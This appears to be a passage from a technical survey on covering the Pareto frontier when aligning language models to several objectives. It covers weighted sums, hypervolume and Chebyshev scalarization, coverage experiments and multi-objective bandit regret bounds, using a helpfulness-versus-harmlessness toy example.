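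In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim for language models, with a guarantee on the number of policies. Their algorithm, PALM, goes through a grid of candidate weights and trains a new policy at a weight only if it cannot show that the existing policies are good enough there. It then discards redundant policies. The proof uses the fact that if two weight vectors are close in every coordinate, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other.

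PALM's guarantee must hold for any rewards, so its candidate grid is finer near the ends, even though the three-response example needs the fewest policies there. This makes the bound on the number of policies loose. For two objectives, with both of PALM's tolerance parameters at 0.1, up to 280 policies may be needed to guarantee a value within 20% of the best, less a further fixed allowance. In experiments with full fine-tuning, small add-on adapters and methods that steer the model during generation, however, PALM's sets generally came closer to the best value than equally large sets from evenly spaced or random weights.

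Das and Dennis proposed a more direct method for getting even spacing, called normal-boundary intersection. With two objectives, it draws a line between the two single-objective optima, marks evenly spaced points on it, and moves outward from each mark at right angles to the line until it reaches the frontier. They proved that evenly distributed parameters then give evenly distributed points, whatever the relative scales of the objectives. However, each point requires solving a constrained optimization problem, whereas SURF leaves the ordinary weighted-sum training unchanged.

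### Tests on a grid world and a language model

Jiang and colleagues compared these approaches on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid to collect one of several treasures, and more valuable ones take longer to reach. Each method produced 16 policies, with β = 1.5, and the methods that train at chosen weights used the same total number of training steps. SURF used 30 rounds with α = 0.3. UMOD, which is also designed for even coverage, fits a model of the frontier and uses it to choose preferences whose predicted points are far apart.

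| Method | Hypervolume (× 1,000) | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 1.83 | 1.09 | 17.2 |
| OLS | 3.69 | 0.99 | 26.9 |
| UMOD | 3.85 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| SURF | 3.87 | 0.08 | 1.5 |

Even weights produced many near-identical routes and less than half of SURF's hypervolume. OLS doubled the hypervolume of even weights but had a worse gap ratio, as one might expect from a method that selects for weighted value rather than distance. SURF's advantage over UMOD is almost entirely in spacing. All of these runs were deterministic except UMOD's, whose results varied little.

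Hypervolume alone can't identify the best set of policies for users who know their weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) points out that a diverse set of suboptimal policies can have a high hypervolume but a low average value across weights.

On a noisier task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, SURF again had the best averages, but the spreads over eight repetitions overlapped. SURF's hypervolume was 1,110 ± 230, compared with 990 ± 170 for UMOD.

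For the language-model test, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward model for the quality of the summary and another for its faithfulness to the post. They trained only a small adapter, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO with β = 0.05. All the runs started from one model trained for 10 epochs at equal weights, and each of the six policies per method then had 12 more epochs. SURF spent the first five of these at evenly spaced weights and adjusted the four middle weights over the remaining seven. With the penalty counted, the results were:

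| Method | Hypervolume | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 5.89 ± 1.15 |
| SURF | 4.03 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.17 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

Results on rewards alone were similar. The coefficient of variation improved most clearly, falling by more than half. The gap ratio also halved, but its spread is too large to conclude much, and the difference in hypervolume is smaller than the variation between batches. Averaging the adapters of the two end policies, which needs no further training, did far worse, with a hypervolume of 0.75 and a gap ratio of 161.

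The ± figures are standard deviations over evaluation batches, so they do not include variation between training runs. The prompts also came from the training split. With α = 0.3, seven rounds reduce the first term of the convergence bound only to 58% of its starting value, so the theorem does not account for the improvement.

Evenly spaced weights also gave clustered trade-offs on a real language model, though the clustering was far milder than in the three-response example. A likely reason is that 12 epochs of adapter training leave the policies well short of the exponential optimum, where clustering is most severe. If so, longer training at the same weights could make the spacing more uneven as each policy improves.

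## Hypervolume scalarization: aiming at a direction instead of a weighted sum

The weights in a weighted sum fix the slope of the frontier at the solution, so a developer can't easily predict where on the frontier the solution will be. Hypervolume scalarization instead takes a direction in reward space and selects the frontier point in that direction. It can reach points where the frontier curves inward, and it has an exact mathematical link to hypervolume.

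### Corner-shaped level lines

Hypervolume scalarization is a variant of *Chebyshev scalarization*, whose classical form Lu and Jiang trace to a 1976 paper by V. Joseph Bowman. Both rules measure a reward vector y from a reference point z and keep only the smallest term:

Chebyshev: min over i of w_i (y_i − z_i)

Hypervolume: (min over i of max(0, y_i − z_i) / λ_i)^M

Here M is the number of objectives, and λ is a direction, given as a unit vector with positive entries. The exponent doesn't affect which vector scores highest, but the link to hypervolume depends on it.

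With two objectives, the vectors that share a hypervolume score form an L. Its corner lies on the ray from z in direction λ. One arm runs straight up from the corner and the other straight to the right, because raising only one reward from there doesn't change the smaller ratio. As the score increases, the corner moves outward along the ray, and the maximizer is the last achievable point the L touches.

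This shape fits into dents. In the earlier example, no weighted sum selects the half-answer B at (0.4, 0.4), which lies in the dent between the full answer A at (1, 0) and the refusal C at (0, 1). But neither A nor C is both above and to the right of B, so neither lies beyond an L with its corner at B.

How often B wins depends on the reference point. With z at (0, 0), A and C score 0 in every direction because each has a zero coordinate, so B always wins. With z at (−0.1, −0.1), B wins for directions between 11° and 79° from the helpfulness axis, A wins below that range, and C wins above it.

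### Why the solution lies on the ray

In a short proof, Zhang places the reference point at the origin and assumes that the ray in direction λ meets the Pareto frontier at αλ for some α > 0.

- Dividing each coordinate of αλ by the matching coordinate of λ gives α every time, so the smallest ratio is α.
- Any other achievable vector y must be lower than αλ in at least one coordinate, or it would dominate αλ.
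- In that coordinate, the ratio for y is below α, so its smallest ratio is below α too.

The point αλ is therefore the only maximizer. Conversely, any frontier point with positive coordinates is the maximizer for the direction from the origin to that point, whatever the shape of the frontier.

If the ray passes through a gap in the frontier, the rule selects a point off the ray, and ties become possible. In the balanced direction, for example, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) have the same score, although the second dominates the first. A developer needs a tie-breaking rule to avoid choosing a solution that is only weakly Pareto optimal.

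For average rewards, a model that can mix its responses freely has no dents in its frontier, so a weighted sum can already reach every point on it. Hypervolume scalarization gives more control over which point is selected. On the straight segment of policies that mix A and C, where a weighted sum offers little control, hypervolume scalarization with a 3 to 1 ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness selects the policy that answers A three quarters of the time.

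### Hypervolume as an average over directions

Golovin and Zhang (2020) proved in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* that the hypervolume of a set of solutions equals a constant times the average, over random directions, of the best scalarized value in the set. With two objectives, the proof amounts to calculating an area in polar coordinates.

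Put the reference point at the origin and write the direction as λ = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0 and π/2. A solution y dominates a box with opposite corners at the origin and y. The ray at angle θ leaves this box through whichever outer side it meets first, at distance min(y_1 / cos θ, y_2 / sin θ). For a set Y, the dominated region is the union of the boxes, so the ray leaves it at the largest of these distances:

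ρ(θ) = max over y in Y of min(y_1 / cos θ, y_2 / sin θ).

A thin slice of angle dθ has area ½ρ(θ)² dθ, and ρ(θ)² is the best hypervolume-scalarized value in the set for that direction. Adding up the slices gives the hypervolume:

HV(Y) = ½ ∫ ρ(θ)² dθ = (π/4) · average of ρ(θ)²,

because the integral over the quarter circle is π/2 times the average. As a check, take a frontier that is a quarter circle of radius 1. Every ray leaves the region at distance 1, so the average is 1 and the formula gives π/4, the area of a quarter disc.

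For M objectives, the same argument gives

HV(Y) = c_M · average over λ of [max over y in Y of s_λ(y)],

where s_λ is the hypervolume scalarization and c_M is the volume of the part of the unit ball in which every coordinate is positive. This is π/4 for two objectives and π/6 for three.

The average is taken over the maximum score in each direction, so different solutions can supply the maximum in different directions. For example, the solutions (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) have a joint hypervolume of 0.39. Either one alone has an average score of 0.31, but together they average 0.50 because each covers the directions in which the other scores badly. Adding (0.5, 0.5) improves the maximum score for directions between 31° and 59° and raises the average to 0.55.

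If the maximum were outside the average, a set's value would be the best average score of any single solution in it, and adding others would gain nothing unless one of them beat that score. Golovin and Zhang note that no formula of that kind can express hypervolume. The order also matters in training. If a developer draws a new direction at every step but trains one policy that doesn't receive the direction as input, the policy learns a single compromise. Covering the frontier requires either a separate policy for each direction or a model that changes its behaviour with the direction.

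The identity also gives a fast way to estimate hypervolume, which is slow to compute exactly for many objectives. A program draws random directions, finds the best score for each and averages the scores. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's concentration bound guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence after about 45,500 directions for two objectives and 1.6 million for five. Each direction needs only divisions and comparisons, with no further training.

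### When Chebyshev scalarization does the same

With two objectives and rewards measured from the reference point, dividing min(w_1 y_1, w_2 y_2) by w_1 w_2 gives min(y_1 / w_2, y_2 / w_1). Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which solution scores highest, so Chebyshev scalarization with weights (w_1, w_2) selects the same solution as hypervolume scalarization in direction (w_2, w_1). If a developer draws unit vectors uniformly from the quarter circle, swapping the coordinates leaves their distribution unchanged, so the two methods produce the same distribution of solutions. If the developer draws the weights uniformly from those that sum to one, the directions are twice as dense in angle near the axes as in the middle.

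Because of the swap, a larger Chebyshev weight on helpfulness produces a *less* helpful policy. Many papers avoid this by measuring each objective's shortfall from an ideal point, which is at least as good as any solution on every objective, and minimizing the largest weighted shortfall. A larger weight on helpfulness then shrinks the shortfall in helpfulness. *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) notes that, with a suitable ideal point, each Pareto-optimal solution has a weight vector that selects it, but that this vector is unknown in advance.

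With three or more objectives, the swap no longer works. Chebyshev scalarization from a reference point aims in the direction (1/w_1, 1/w_2, 1/w_3), rescaled to length 1. For example, weights of roughly (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) give the direction (0.98, 0.14, 0.14), close to the first axis. Inverting uniformly drawn weights therefore crowds the directions towards the axes. With three objectives, about 17% lie within 10° of an axis, compared with 5% for uniform directions. A developer can avoid this crowding by drawing uniform directions and using their inverses as Chebyshev weights.

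Zhang compared the methods on artificial three-objective frontiers of several shapes. Hypervolume scalarization generally gained hypervolume faster than Chebyshev on dented frontiers, while Chebyshev was faster on some convex ones. Weighted sums lagged behind both, even on convex frontiers. But in Golovin and Zhang's two-objective tests, the advantage over weighted sums was hard to see when the frontier was almost convex.

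### Even angles, uneven distances

Zhang describes the solutions from uniform directions as uniformly spread in angle, but the distances between them along the frontier can still vary. On the straight segment between A and C, angles of 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90° give gaps of 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41. (At 0° and 90°, the solution is the limit as the direction approaches the axis.) These gaps are far more even than those from the weighted sums in the last section, but the result depends on two choices the developer has to make.

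One is the scale of the rewards. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 while harmlessness still runs from 0 to 1, half of the segment lies within 6° of the helpfulness axis, so about 94% of directions drawn uniformly select points on the other half.

The other is the reference point. With the reference point at (−1, −1), the original segment spans only the angles between 27° and 63°, so 59% of directions miss it and select A or C. Moving the reference point back therefore produces many copies of the extreme policies. Adding a constant to one reward has a similar effect unless the reference point shifts by the same amount, whereas a weighted sum would select the same policy as before. This difference matters for learned rewards because their zero point is arbitrary.

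### Scoring averages or scoring single responses

So far, y has stood for any reward vector. For a language model, it can be the policy's average rewards or the rewards of a single response, and as in the earlier Chebyshev example, the choice can change the best policy. With a weighted sum the two are equivalent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The smallest of several numbers has no such property. In the balanced direction, with z at (0, 0), the scores are:

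| Policy | Score of the average rewards | Average score of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always C | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A or C on a coin flip | 0.50 | 0 |

Scoring the averages selects the coin flip, and scoring each response selects B.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the score of the averages the *scalarized expected return* and the average of the scores the *expected scalarized return*. The two can also disagree when the score isn't a minimum. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, where the score is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns. An even mix of the two extreme actions has the higher scalarized expected return, log 25 against log 16 for the middle action. But the mix's expected scalarized return is only log 9, so the middle action wins on that measure.

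The right version depends on what the user experiences. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends scoring single outcomes when a user benefits from one execution of the policy, and averages when the benefit comes from many. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) contrast a patient, who is treated once, with a company that processes large numbers of videos and cares about its average power use and delay. Someone who asks a chatbot one question is in the patient's position. The coin-flip policy gives them either a full answer or a refusal, so its balanced averages don't help them. If they want help and caution in the same answer, the developer should score single responses.

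Scoring single responses with the same rewards in the balanced direction ranks a half-answer above a refusal, even when the question is dangerous and a refusal is the right answer. With z at (−0.1, −0.1), the refusal scores highest only for directions within about 11° of the harmlessness axis. Scoring averages allows full answers to harmless questions and refusals of dangerous ones, but it doesn't ensure that the dangerous questions are the ones refused.

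A developer may also care about both levels and want, for example, a minimum quality in every response and a balance across all of them. Mertens and colleagues make the same point about workplace exposure to toxic substances, where one large dose can do harm and so can many small ones over time. Kim, Suh and colleagues handle such cases by transforming the rewards of each outcome, averaging the results and then applying a second non-linear rule to the averages.

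The usual hypervolume plots place each policy at its average rewards. A policy that flips a coin between A and C therefore appears at the same point as one whose every response scores (0.5, 0.5), so good coverage on the plot doesn't guarantee a good range of individual answers.

### What each version requires of training

Scoring single responses needs little change to the training algorithm, because the developer can combine all the rewards for a response into one score and use it as an ordinary reward. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues for non-linear transformations of this kind because several slightly positive rewards can offset a critically low one in a weighted sum.

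This version is harder in tasks that give rewards at many steps. Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear score doesn't split into present and future parts, so the Bellman equation, on which many reinforcement-learning methods rely, no longer holds. The best next action can depend on the rewards collected so far, so the policy needs them as an input. This problem doesn't arise when a language model receives its rewards only once, for a complete response.

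The exponent in hypervolume scalarization now matters, because the KL penalty makes the optimal policy depend on the size of the differences between scores. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the balanced direction answers B 92% of the time with the square and 99% without it.

Scoring averages is harder to fit into ordinary training, because the value of one response depends on the policy's other responses. For example, a refusal is valuable if the policy is otherwise too compliant, but worthless if it already refuses too much. The policy must also be free to randomize. If a developer trains a model to choose between two responses with equal probability, then deploys it so that it always picks the most likely next word, users get only one of the two.

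Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, turn the problem into a series of weighted sums. They use a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarization, measured from an ideal point I:

u(J) = −τ log Σ_i exp(w_i (I_i − J_i) / τ),

where J is the vector of average rewards and a small τ brings the rule close to the exact minimum. Each step has three parts:

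1. Measure the policy's current average rewards.
2. Give each objective a weight proportional to w_i exp(w_i (I_i − J_i) / τ), which grows with its shortfall.
3. Improve the policy on that weighted sum, with a KL penalty for moving away from the *previous* policy.

For example, with equal preference weights of 0.5, an ideal point of (1, 1) and τ = 0.1, current averages of (0.8, 0.2) put about 95% of the weight on harmlessness. Once the averages are equal, the weights are too, so A and C tie and B scores lower. B's probability then shrinks, while the penalty preserves the balance between A and C. The policy approaches the coin flip between A and C, which is not the unique optimum of any single weighted sum without a penalty.

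For finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each preference vector with positive entries has exactly one optimal vector of average rewards. This optimal vector is Pareto optimal and changes continuously with the preferences. The proofs don't cover neural networks.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) also reduces the problem to weighted sums for language models. The method starts with a target set of acceptable average rewards, such as all vectors whose smallest entry is above a threshold, and repeatedly trains the policy in the direction that brings its penalized averages closer to that set. If a developer already has an optimal policy for each objective, they can solve each weighted sum by raising each policy's response probabilities to the power of its objective's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling. The practical version of the method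 therefore needs almost no further training. The paper introduces its non-linear rule as a score for single responses, but the target set applies to averages, so the two formulations would select different policies on the three-response example.

The smooth Chebyshev method in Lu and Jiang's comparison also works on averages. It compares each objective's mean reward over a batch with the highest reward seen so far and increases the weights of objectives that lag behind. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it finished a single run with 44% accuracy on maths problems, while linear scalarization averaged 36% over three runs. The Chebyshev run's accuracy had still fallen at least 10 percentage points from its peak. Adjusting the weights may have helped, but it did not ensure that training reached the intended trade-off.

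## Regret guarantees when each objective can be measured with noise

Random directions will eventually cover a frontier, but a developer needs to know how many policies that takes and how many more are needed because the measurements are noisy. Theorists have studied this in *bandit* problems, which are simpler than language-model training. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward for each pick. With several objectives, the reward is a vector. The results are bounds on *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome, and what they guarantee depends on how that shortfall is defined.

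### What each kind of regret certifies

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) considers three arms with average rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). These are the same as the rewards of the full answer A, the refusal C and the half-answer B from the earlier sections.

*Pareto regret* sums the gap of the chosen arm over all rounds, where an arm's gap is the largest ε such that some other arm is better by at least ε on every objective. All three arms have a gap of zero, so a learner who always picks A has no Pareto regret. More generally, if another arm is better by ε on every objective, its weighted sum is higher by at least ε for any non-negative weights that sum to one. An algorithm with low regret on one fixed weighted sum therefore has low Pareto regret too. But if a deployment later requires at least 0.3 on both objectives,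 only B qualifies, and such an algorithm may have rarely tried it.

The gap can also be zero for a dominated arm. For example, B dominates an arm at (0.4, 0.3), but that arm's gap is zero because no arm improves on it in both objectives. Elahi and colleagues therefore also study *Pareto-violation regret*, which counts every pick of a dominated arm, however small the difference. A learner that always picks A has no violation regret either.

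An algorithm can still learn the whole Pareto set while keeping this regret low. In one of the paper's algorithms, a version of *Thompson sampling*, the learner draws average rewards that are plausible given the data so far, finds the arms that would be Pareto optimal under those rewards, and picks one of them at random. It also occasionally picks from all the arms. If the measurements can continue to distinguish between possible Pareto sets, the expected number of rounds in which the learner's Pareto set is wrong grows only as √T over T rounds.

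*Scalarized regret* is the shortfall for one weight vector or direction. As Golovin and Zhang stress, a bound on it guarantees convergence to only one point of the frontier. *Hypervolume regret* is the hypervolume of the whole frontier minus that of the solutions found. By the identity in the last section, it equals a constant times the average scalarized regret over all directions, where the regret in each direction is that of the best solution found so far for that direction.

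With the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), the measures compare as follows:

| Arms tried | Pareto regret | Scalarized regret, all weight on helpfulness | Scalarized regret, balanced direction | Hypervolume regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced column uses hypervolume scalarization. Only the last column registers the benefit of adding C to A.

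*Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) reports both hypervolume coverage and scalarized regret, but its coverage measure also includes random mixtures of the arms tried. A and C together therefore give full coverage, because a coin flip between them beats B.

### Learning the objectives while aiming at random directions

Golovin and Zhang proved their regret bounds for *Bayesian optimization*, a family of methods for maximizing functions that are expensive to measure. The methods model each unknown function with a *Gaussian process*, which gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every input. The standard deviation shrinks near inputs that someone has already measured. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

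1. Draw a random direction λ.
2. For every input x, compute an optimistic value of each objective, the estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB).
3. Choose the x whose vector of optimistic values has the highest hypervolume-scalarized score in direction λ.
4. Measure all the objectives at x, with noise, and update each Gaussian process separately.

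The optimism makes the algorithm try inputs whose objective values are uncertain. Thompson sampling also works, and replaces the optimistic values with a random draw from each Gaussian process.

The theorem adds up the hypervolume regret after each of the first T measurements and bounds the sum by a constant times

M² √(n γ_T T log T),

for M objectives and n input dimensions. The quantity γ_T measures how much T measurements can reveal about the functions, and for one common model of smooth functions it grows only as a power of log T. New points never reduce the hypervolume, so the regret after T measurements is at most the average over the rounds so far. According to the theorem, it therefore falls roughly as 1/√T for any number of objectives.

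However, the proof leaves out part of the regret. It starts from an average over all directions but ends with each input's regret in the direction just drawn, which is the direction the algorithm chose that input to suit. If there were no noise and the objectives were fully known, every input would be optimal for its own direction, so all these regrets would be zero and the argument would imply that a single point covers the whole frontier. The bound is therefore better read as a bound on the regret from learning the objectives. With four or more objectives, a 1/√T rate would also contradict a lower bound that Zhang later proved for every algorithm.

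Golovin and Zhang tested the algorithm on pairs of standard benchmark functions with 8, 16 or 24 inputs and 70 measurements per run. The UCB version beat random search and an evolutionary method in all cases. Hypervolume scalarization did slightly better than weighted sums, but its advantage was smaller when measurements were noisy.

The same paper shows how to turn any single-objective optimizer into a multi-objective one. A developer draws random directions, runs the optimizer once for each, and keeps all the solutions. If every run gets within ε of the best score for its direction, the hypervolume regret is at most a constant times ε, given enough directions. The introduction gives the number of directions as about 1/ε^M, but the theorem and its proof require about 1/ε^(M+1).

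For a fixed set of solutions, about 1/ε² random directions are enough to estimate the hypervolume within ε. But here the solutions depend on the directions, so the estimate has to be accurate for every set the procedure might return. The proof approximates all possible frontiers on a fine grid and checks them together, which multiplies the number of directions by about 1/ε^(M−1).

The result is far from practical. With two objectives scaled between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives about 163,000 directions, even without its logarithms and hidden constant. Using that many directions would guarantee a hypervolume within 0.39 of the frontier's, which is at most 1. Golovin and Zhang say that this bound is not tight.

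### How many points a frontier needs

Zhang studies the part of the regret that remains even when there is nothing to learn. If a developer can find the exact best solution for any direction, draws T directions at random and keeps the T solutions, they will still leave some hypervolume uncovered.

The abstract gives a rate of T^(−1/M) and says that the lower bound matches it. The theorems prove something weaker. The upper bound is of order T^(−1/(M+1)), plus a term of order T^(−1/2) for unlucky draws, and the lower bound is of order T^(−1/(M−1)). The paper treats the difference as a small constant in the exponent's denominator, but it has a large effect on how many times more points it takes to halve each bound:

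| Objectives | Upper bound in the theorem | Rate in the abstract | Lower bound in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

For example, a developer with ten policies and five objectives would need 640 policies to halve the upper bound. The lower bound implies that on some frontiers any method would need at least 160, up to constant factors.

The quarter circle of radius 1, whose hypervolume is 0.785, is an easy frontier to check. Eleven policies at evenly spaced angles, including both ends, leave 0.043 uncovered, and 21 policies leave 0.020. Doubling the number of segments halves the regret, as in the lower bound. Random angles leave about twice as much uncovered on average, but doubling the number of policies still halves the regret. The theorem's factor of 8 is much larger than needed on this frontier.

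Counting random mixtures of the policies greatly reduces the uncovered amount, to 0.003 with the 11 policies and 0.0008 with the 21. Zhang's lower bound does not count mixtures, so a developer who cares only about average rewards may need far fewer policies than the bound implies.

The developer already has the best solution for each of the T directions drawn, so the solutions found have the same average score over those directions as the whole frontier. Any regret must come from the other directions. To get the upper bound on regret, the proof bounds the difference between the average score over the drawn directions and the average over all directions, once for the whole frontier and once for the solutions found.

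For the whole frontier, the error from sampling directions is of order 1/√T, as in ordinary sampling. The error is larger for the solutions found because they fit the drawn directions, much as a model fits its training data. The proof relies on the best score changing smoothly with the direction, so a good score in one direction implies a good score nearby. Each added objective increases the number of directions needed to cover the space closely enough, which is why the number of objectives, M, appears in the exponent.

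Smoothness requires every reward to exceed the reference point by some fixed margin, and a small margin makes the hidden constant large. A and C violate this condition when the reference point is (0, 0). The proof also treats a direction as having M free coordinates, although its unit length leaves only M − 1. A sharper argument might therefore bring the upper bound closer to the lower one.

For the lower bound, Zhang uses the part of a unit sphere where every coordinate is positive as the frontier and divides it into about (1/ε)^(M−1) patches of width ε. If a patch contains no solution, a small box just below the patch's centre, with sides proportional to ε, stays uncovered, because a solution from another patch could dominate the whole box only by lying outside the sphere.

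Each empty patch therefore leaves a volume of about ε^M uncovered. If there are far fewer solutions than patches, most patches are empty, and the total loss is about ε^M × (1/ε)^(M−1) = ε. So reducing the regret to ε requires at least about (1/ε)^(M−1) solutions, wherever the algorithm places them.

### Estimation error and coverage error in linear bandits

Zhang then adds noise. In a *linear bandit*, an action is a vector a with d entries, and its average reward on objective i is θ_i · a, where the vector θ_i is unknown. Each measurement adds independent noise with a mean of zero. The algorithm, ExploreUCB, alternates between two kinds of round:

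- In an exploration round, it plays the next action from a fixed set that covers all d dimensions, so that the data eventually reveal every θ_i.
- In the other rounds, it finds the range of plausible values for each θ_i, computes the highest plausible reward of every action on every objective, draws a random direction, and plays the action with the best hypervolume-scalarized score.

With M fixed, the hypervolume regret after T rounds is at most of order

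d √(log T / T) + T^(−1/(M+1)).

The term d √(log T / T) is the estimation error from not knowing the rewards. The number of objectives affects it only through a logarithm. Each objective has its own measurements, and hypervolume scalarization keeps only the smallest ratio, so errors on different objectives don't add up as they can in a sum.

The term T^(−1/(M+1)) is the coverage error from having finitely many points, which Golovin and Zhang's proof omits. With at least two objectives, this error shrinks more slowly than the estimation error. More precise measurements don't reduce it, so past some point a developer gains more from training another policy than from measuring the existing ones again.

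Zhang tested the algorithm with 2, 6 and 10 objectives, four-dimensional actions, and 100 or 200 rounds. Zhang made objectives conflict by setting one parameter vector close to the negative of another, which gives a frontier with no dents and varying curvature. Even on this frontier, hypervolume scalarization gained the most hypervolume, followed by Chebyshev scalarization and then weighted sums. The advantage of hypervolume scalarization was clearest with 10 objectives, while weighted sums did fairly well with up to five. Drawing weights from a box based on each objective's range did worse than drawing directions uniformly.

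Unit vectors with four entries form a three-dimensional surface, so the frontier had at most three dimensions even with 10 objectives. The experiment therefore supports the choice of scalarization but does not test how coverage degrades when all 10 objectives can vary freely.

Zhang also compared random hypervolume scalarization with *expected hypervolume improvement* on noisy pairs of benchmark functions. The latter measures the input with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. Both methods were competitive after 160 measurements, but expected hypervolume improvement concentrated on the middle of the frontier, while random scalarization also found the extremes.

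### Choosing a few policies from many

A developer who already has a pool of candidate policies may want to offer users only a few. *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In each round, the learner picks a *slate* of k policies from n candidates and measures them. The regret compares the slate's hypervolume with that of the best slate of the same size, so it doesn't penalize the learner for parts of the frontier that k policies could never cover.

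The THV-UCB algorithm computes an optimistic reward vector for each candidate and builds the slate greedily, each time adding the candidate that most increases the optimistic hypervolume. Finding the best slate exactly is computationally hard even with known rewards. Greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best hypervolume, so regret is measured against that fraction of the best.

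Over T rounds, the total regret is at most of order M√(nkT log T), so the average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T. The number of objectives multiplies the bound and no longer appears in the exponent, because the bound covers only the learner's choice among existing candidates. On artificial frontiers of four shapes, with two to five objectives, THV-UCB had the highest hypervolume of the methods compared, and its lead grew with the number of objectives.

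### Identifying the Pareto set

*Pareto set identification* is a stricter goal than finding a good slate. The learner must state which of K options are Pareto optimal and be right with probability at least 1 − δ. This takes many measurements when options are nearly tied. The average of N measurements has an error of about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so resolving a difference of Δ takes about σ²/Δ² measurements.

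Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, use a definition of the gap Δ_i that covers both kinds of option. For a dominated option, it is the amount that someone would have to add to all its rewards before no other option dominated it. For a Pareto-optimal option, it reflects how close the option is to dominating another optimal one or being dominated by it, and how clearly the dominated options fall short. The difficulty of the whole problem is

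H = 1/Δ_1² + … + 1/Δ_K².

Suppose a developer adds a fourth response, D, at (0.3, 0.3) to A, B and C. B dominates D by 0.1 on both objectives, so B and D each have a gap of 0.1. A and C have gaps of 0.4, and H is 212.5. If D moves to (0.35, 0.35), the gaps of B and D halve and H rises to 812.5, nearly four times as much. Almost all of that total comes from the difficulty of telling B from D.

The inverse-square law applies to any reliable method, not just averaging. Crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024) explain in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* that such a method must collect enough evidence to rule out every set of average rewards that would give a different answer. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, one measurement of an option gives evidence equal to half the squared distance between its true average and its average in the alternative set.

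Raising D by 0.05 on one objective and lowering B by 0.05 on the same objective would be enough to make D Pareto optimal. With N measurements of each response, the evidence against this alternative is 0.0025N. Being right 95% of the time requires evidence of about 2.65, and therefore at least 1,060 measurements of each response. Halving the gap between B and D raises this number to about 4,240.

Good algorithms concentrate their measurements on the options that are hardest to classify. The method of Kone and colleagues divides a fixed measurement budget into rounds. In each round, it measures all the remaining options, estimates their gaps, and classifies those with the largest gaps, which leaves the rest of the budget for options with smaller gaps. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially as the total budget grows.

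If an option's average rewards depend linearly on h known features, measuring one option also gives information about the others. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) shows that the difficulty of identifying the Pareto set then depends mainly on the h smallest gaps instead of all K.

Minimum standards can save measurements too. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, look for the best trade-offs among options that meet known requirements, such as a minimum level on each objective. They show that finding every acceptable option before comparing them can waste arbitrarily many measurements. For example, an option right at the minimum level may take very many measurements to classify, even though an acceptable option clearly dominates it.

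Exact identification gets harder as the policies cover the frontier more densely. On the straight segment between A and C, 11 evenly spaced policies have gaps of 0.1, so H is 1,100. With 21 policies, the gaps are 0.05 and H is 8,400. Most of the extra sampling goes into comparing neighbouring policies that users could hardly tell apart.

An approximate Pareto set is usually enough. *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Ararat and Tekin, 2023) shows that finding one within a tolerance ε takes at most about (K/ε²) log(1/δ) measurements, however small the gaps are, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. It also lets users narrow the range of acceptable weights. In an example from radiation therapy, the objectives are effect on the tumour and avoidance of damage to healthy tissue. All four treatments are Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing and one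 that destroys the surrounding tissue. If each objective must have at least 29% of the weight, only the other two treatments remain.

### From bandit rounds to training runs

These guarantees assume that the noise averages to zero, so that the average of repeated measurements converges on the true reward. Errors in a reward model don't average out. The guarantees also assume that the learner observes each objective directly as a number, which human comparisons don't provide.

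These guarantees also assume that each scalarized problem can be solved. Zhang's coverage theorem uses exact maximizers, and ExploreUCB finds the exact best action under its optimistic estimates. A fine-tuning run, however, stops short of the optimum by an unknown amount. Golovin and Zhang's reduction allows each run to fall short by up to ε, but this shortfall remains in the hypervolume regret bound no matter how many directions are drawn.

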